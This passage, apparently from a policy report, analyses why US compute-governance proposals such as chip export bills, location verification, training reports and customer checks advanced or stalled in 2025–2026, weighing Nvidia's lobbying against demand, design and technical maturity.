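CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (1 December 2026) gives a larger figure of nearly $10.5 million for a campaign to protect technology sales to China. According to the article, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped run the campaign, partly through the Semiconductor Industry Association. Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, subtracted Nvidia's and the association's own totals for 2025 and could not trace the remaining $3.7 million in the filings. Outside lobbying firms or spending in other years might account for it.

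Lobbying totals for the whole industry are even less useful here, because they combine the spending of companies on opposite sides of the argument over chip exports. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. That figure adds Nvidia's spending to that of Anthropic, whose chief executive, Khawam reports, has compared selling AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

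Nvidia had very good access to the government. According to CBS News' sources, Teter spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department contains BIS. In early 2026 the company's lobbyists contacted both chambers of Congress, the Commerce Department, the Treasury and the National Security Council, among others. Four of the five lobbyists had previously worked in government. Huang sits on the President's council of science advisers and has travelled abroad with Trump, the Revolving Door Project notes.

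Huang's access to political leaders didn't always help him. He was due to meet Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson at the White House on 29 September 2026, according to Mills. Six weeks later, Johnson described a growing consensus for limits on chip exports.

### Did the lobbying decide anything?

Nvidia's filings list several of the measures, so readers can compare the filings with what happened next. The first two rows use filings reported by Quiver Quantitative, which tracks lobbying disclosures.

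| Quarter | Spending on all issues | Measures named | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | $940,000 | AI Diffusion Rule | The administration cancelled it in May 2025 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $1.46 million | Chip Security Act and the 2026 defence bill | Negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.29 million | Chip Security Act, AI Overwatch Act, Remote Access Security Act | All three advanced in the House |

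In the last of these quarters, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the other two bills by 42 to 0 and 42 to 2. Lobbying was not enough to stop a popular bill in a recorded vote, but it may have weakened the texts or slowed the Remote Access Security Act in the Senate.

The GAIN AI Act, which would have given American chip buyers priority over Chinese ones, is the best evidence that lobbying can matter. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called its removal in closed negotiations a "massive lobbying win". But Nvidia had White House support, and the outcome was a defeat for some large cloud companies that buy its chips, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

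The timing of a meeting is weak evidence that it influenced a decision. Huang met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2025, as a photograph published by NOTUS shows. Bloomberg Law reported the same day that lawmakers had kept the GAIN AI Act out of the defence bill, so the meeting probably came too late to affect that decision, though earlier conversations could have.

A lobbying group's success rate can also overstate its influence. TechNet advertises that its position prevailed on 87% of the 808 state bills it worked on in 2025. Most bills fail whether or not anyone lobbies against them, so a group that mainly opposes bills would win often even if it had no influence.

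The amount spent also doesn't show that lobbying worked. Nvidia's less advanced chips brought in $2.4 billion in China in one recent quarter. Measured in revenue, a $4.97 million lobbying budget would pay for itself if it raised the chance of keeping one such quarter's sales by about 0.2 percentage points. Spending that much would make sense even for a company that expected to lose most of its lobbying fights.

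None of this evidence concerns the 2024 proposals on customer checks and training reports, or a standalone chip registry. Companies may well have lobbied against these three proposals, but the filings for 2025 and 2026 don't mention them. The evidence that industry resistance weakened chip export bills is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it caused the three proposals to fail.

### What researchers, officials and companies blamed

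Ansari blames immature technology, and partly the people who proposed it. He argues that policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists wrote most of the literature without checking whether engineers could build the mechanisms, how much they would cost, or which attackers they would have to withstand. This criticism is fair for many treaty proposals but less so for the designers of usage limits, who published circuit sizes and timetables. It has little bearing on customer checks or training reports.

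Campaign groups tend to blame industry money. Issue One calculated that eight large technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and says such companies have undermined national security. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". "All" is too strong, because some AI companies favour more oversight, as POGO's article notes. Neither Issue One nor Steinhauser identifies a compute proposal that lobbying defeated.

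Rehman claims more narrowly that pressure from the chip industry lengthened the deadlines in the Chip Security Act. This is plausible because the changes match what the industry wanted, but Rehman presents it as an assumption.

When members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, they said the technology did exist. Nvidia did not publicly confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Representative Bill Foster later said the company had privately agreed that it did. According to the same article, he did not ask why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. The obvious reason is that a chipmaker may lose some customers if it tracks them and a rival doesn't.

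Others thought some of the measures deserved to fail. Nvidia and AMD argue that broad limits on sales push China to build its own chips. Khawam writes that David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, took a similar view and preferred to keep Chinese AI running on American hardware. Mills cites a forecast by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to 8% by the end of 2026, while Huawei's would rise to about half. The forecast gives the argument some support, but US policy can't explain the whole change because Beijing was also steering its companies towards domestic chips. The argument is also about sales limits, so it doesn't apply to measures such as a location check in Malaysia, which wouldn't take a customer away from Nvidia in China.

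After BIS opened licensing for the H200, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argued that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, and that only a ban made sense. If he is right, customer certificates and other conditions on sales to China cannot work, because nobody can enforce them once the chips are there. His argument is weaker for other countries, where American inspectors can visit.

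The failure of usage limits so far is the easiest to justify. Nobody had shown that the locks would hold against an owner with a laboratory, and a working system would have let one government switch off another's data centres. The failure of training reports is the hardest to justify, because they would have required very little work from a few large companies and given the government information it had no other regular way to get.

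### Keeping chips from China and overseeing AI

Much of the demand in Congress was for keeping chips from China rather than overseeing AI development. Location checks would help with the export problem but do almost nothing for oversight. The government could use them to learn that 10,000 chips were in Texas or Singapore, but not whether their owner was training a dangerous model. Training reports would help the government oversee developers, including American ones who had never sent a chip abroad, but would hardly help keep chips from China. Registries and customer checks could serve either aim, depending on who must report and who reads the results.

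Large majorities in the House voted for bills about China, while the training reports were required by an executive order that a new president could revoke on his own. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm, but the compute measures that reached a recorded vote in 2026 were about chip exports and remote access.

Demand for one aim can even weaken demand for the other. If the main goal is to stay ahead of China, any rule that slows American developers seems to help China. Trump combined the two ideas when he rejected "brakes" and said the United States was "way ahead of China with AI". The chip bills treat China as an adversary, but an agreement to monitor training runs would need its cooperation. A senator could therefore vote for all three chip bills and, without contradiction, oppose any international inspection of American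 data centres.

This distinction explains the stalled customer checks better than a lack of demand does, because no one in Congress was worried about most of the foreign customers the 2024 proposal covered.

### The best case and worst case for each explanation

Industry resistance explains the changes to the Chip Security Act better than it explains what happened to the other five proposals. Chipmakers objected to kill switches and untested tracking, and the next draft protected them on both points. But the bill is also the strongest counterexample to the claim that industry resistance blocks proposals, because it got closer to law than any of the others even though Nvidia, AMD and their trade groups had lobbied on it for more than a year.

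Technical immaturity best explains why international monitoring stalled, because two hostile states would need hardware that both trust, and nobody has built it. It explains the failure of training reports least well, because BIS had already run a mandatory survey with existing tools. It explains the failure of customer checks almost as poorly, since banks have identified their customers for decades.

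Design flaws are hardest to rule out as the obstacle for usage limits, because an importing country could object to foreign control over its chips even if the engineering were perfect. But the Chip Security Act advanced after its drafters weakened it against smugglers by accepting audits that chip owners can prepare for. For location verification, "better design" mostly meant a bill that cost companies less, and the stricter version would quite possibly have reached the same point a little later.

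Demand best explains why training reports stopped and location checks advanced, since the technology didn't change much in either case. The strongest counterexample is the customer identity rule, which stalled despite a presidential order, a familiar model in banking and growing concern about Chinese renters. Any failure can also be taken as proof that nobody wanted the measure enough, so the evidence of demand has to come from something other than the outcome, such as the March 2026 committee vote or Trump's revocation of the executive order.

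On balance, demand explains more of the differences among the six proposals than design does. Design mattered most in determining which measure benefited when legislators began to worry about smuggling.

### How the causes affect one another

The four causes aren't independent, so giving each a percentage of the blame would be misleading. For example, companies can lobby to reduce demand for a rule as well as to change its text. In 2025 Nvidia was portraying the proposed priority for American chip buyers as the product of left-wing paranoia spread by "A.I. doomers", according to a New York Times report relayed by TipRanks. Republicans had proposed the rules, so Nvidia seems to have been trying to reduce support for them within that party.

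A similar campaign appeared just before the committee vote on the AI Overwatch Act in January 2026. Khawam reports that around a dozen conservative influencers posted near-identical criticisms within two days, and that two made the same typo. Several had ties to a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns. Nobody has established who organised the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. The committee still approved the bill, 42 to 2.

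Weak demand also keeps the technology immature. Known grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 came to $4.1 million, less than Nvidia spent on lobbying in 2025. Because no government wanted the devices, chipmakers had no customer for them and researchers had little money to build prototypes. Opponents could then truthfully object that nobody had tested the technology. That objection gives legislators a reason to wait, and the tests go unfunded in the meantime.

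Strong demand can reverse this. During the scandal, Nvidia announced that many of its foreign cloud customers would have to install tracking software, which a year earlier it had planned to make optional. Because the software already existed, pressure worked within weeks. The same pressure could not have produced a secure usage limit by December, because that needs new hardware and probably several years.

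Some proposals therefore needed only one decision to be adopted, while others needed several changes at once. A president who wanted training reports could order another survey under existing law. A registry would need a Commerce Secretary willing to use the optional power in the Chip Security Act, if that clause survives. Customer checks would need both a willing administration and some way to reach foreign cloud companies. Governments that wanted usage limits would have to pay for years of engineering and settle who may sign the licences. International monitoring would take similarly long research, and the US and Chinese governments would both have to want it.
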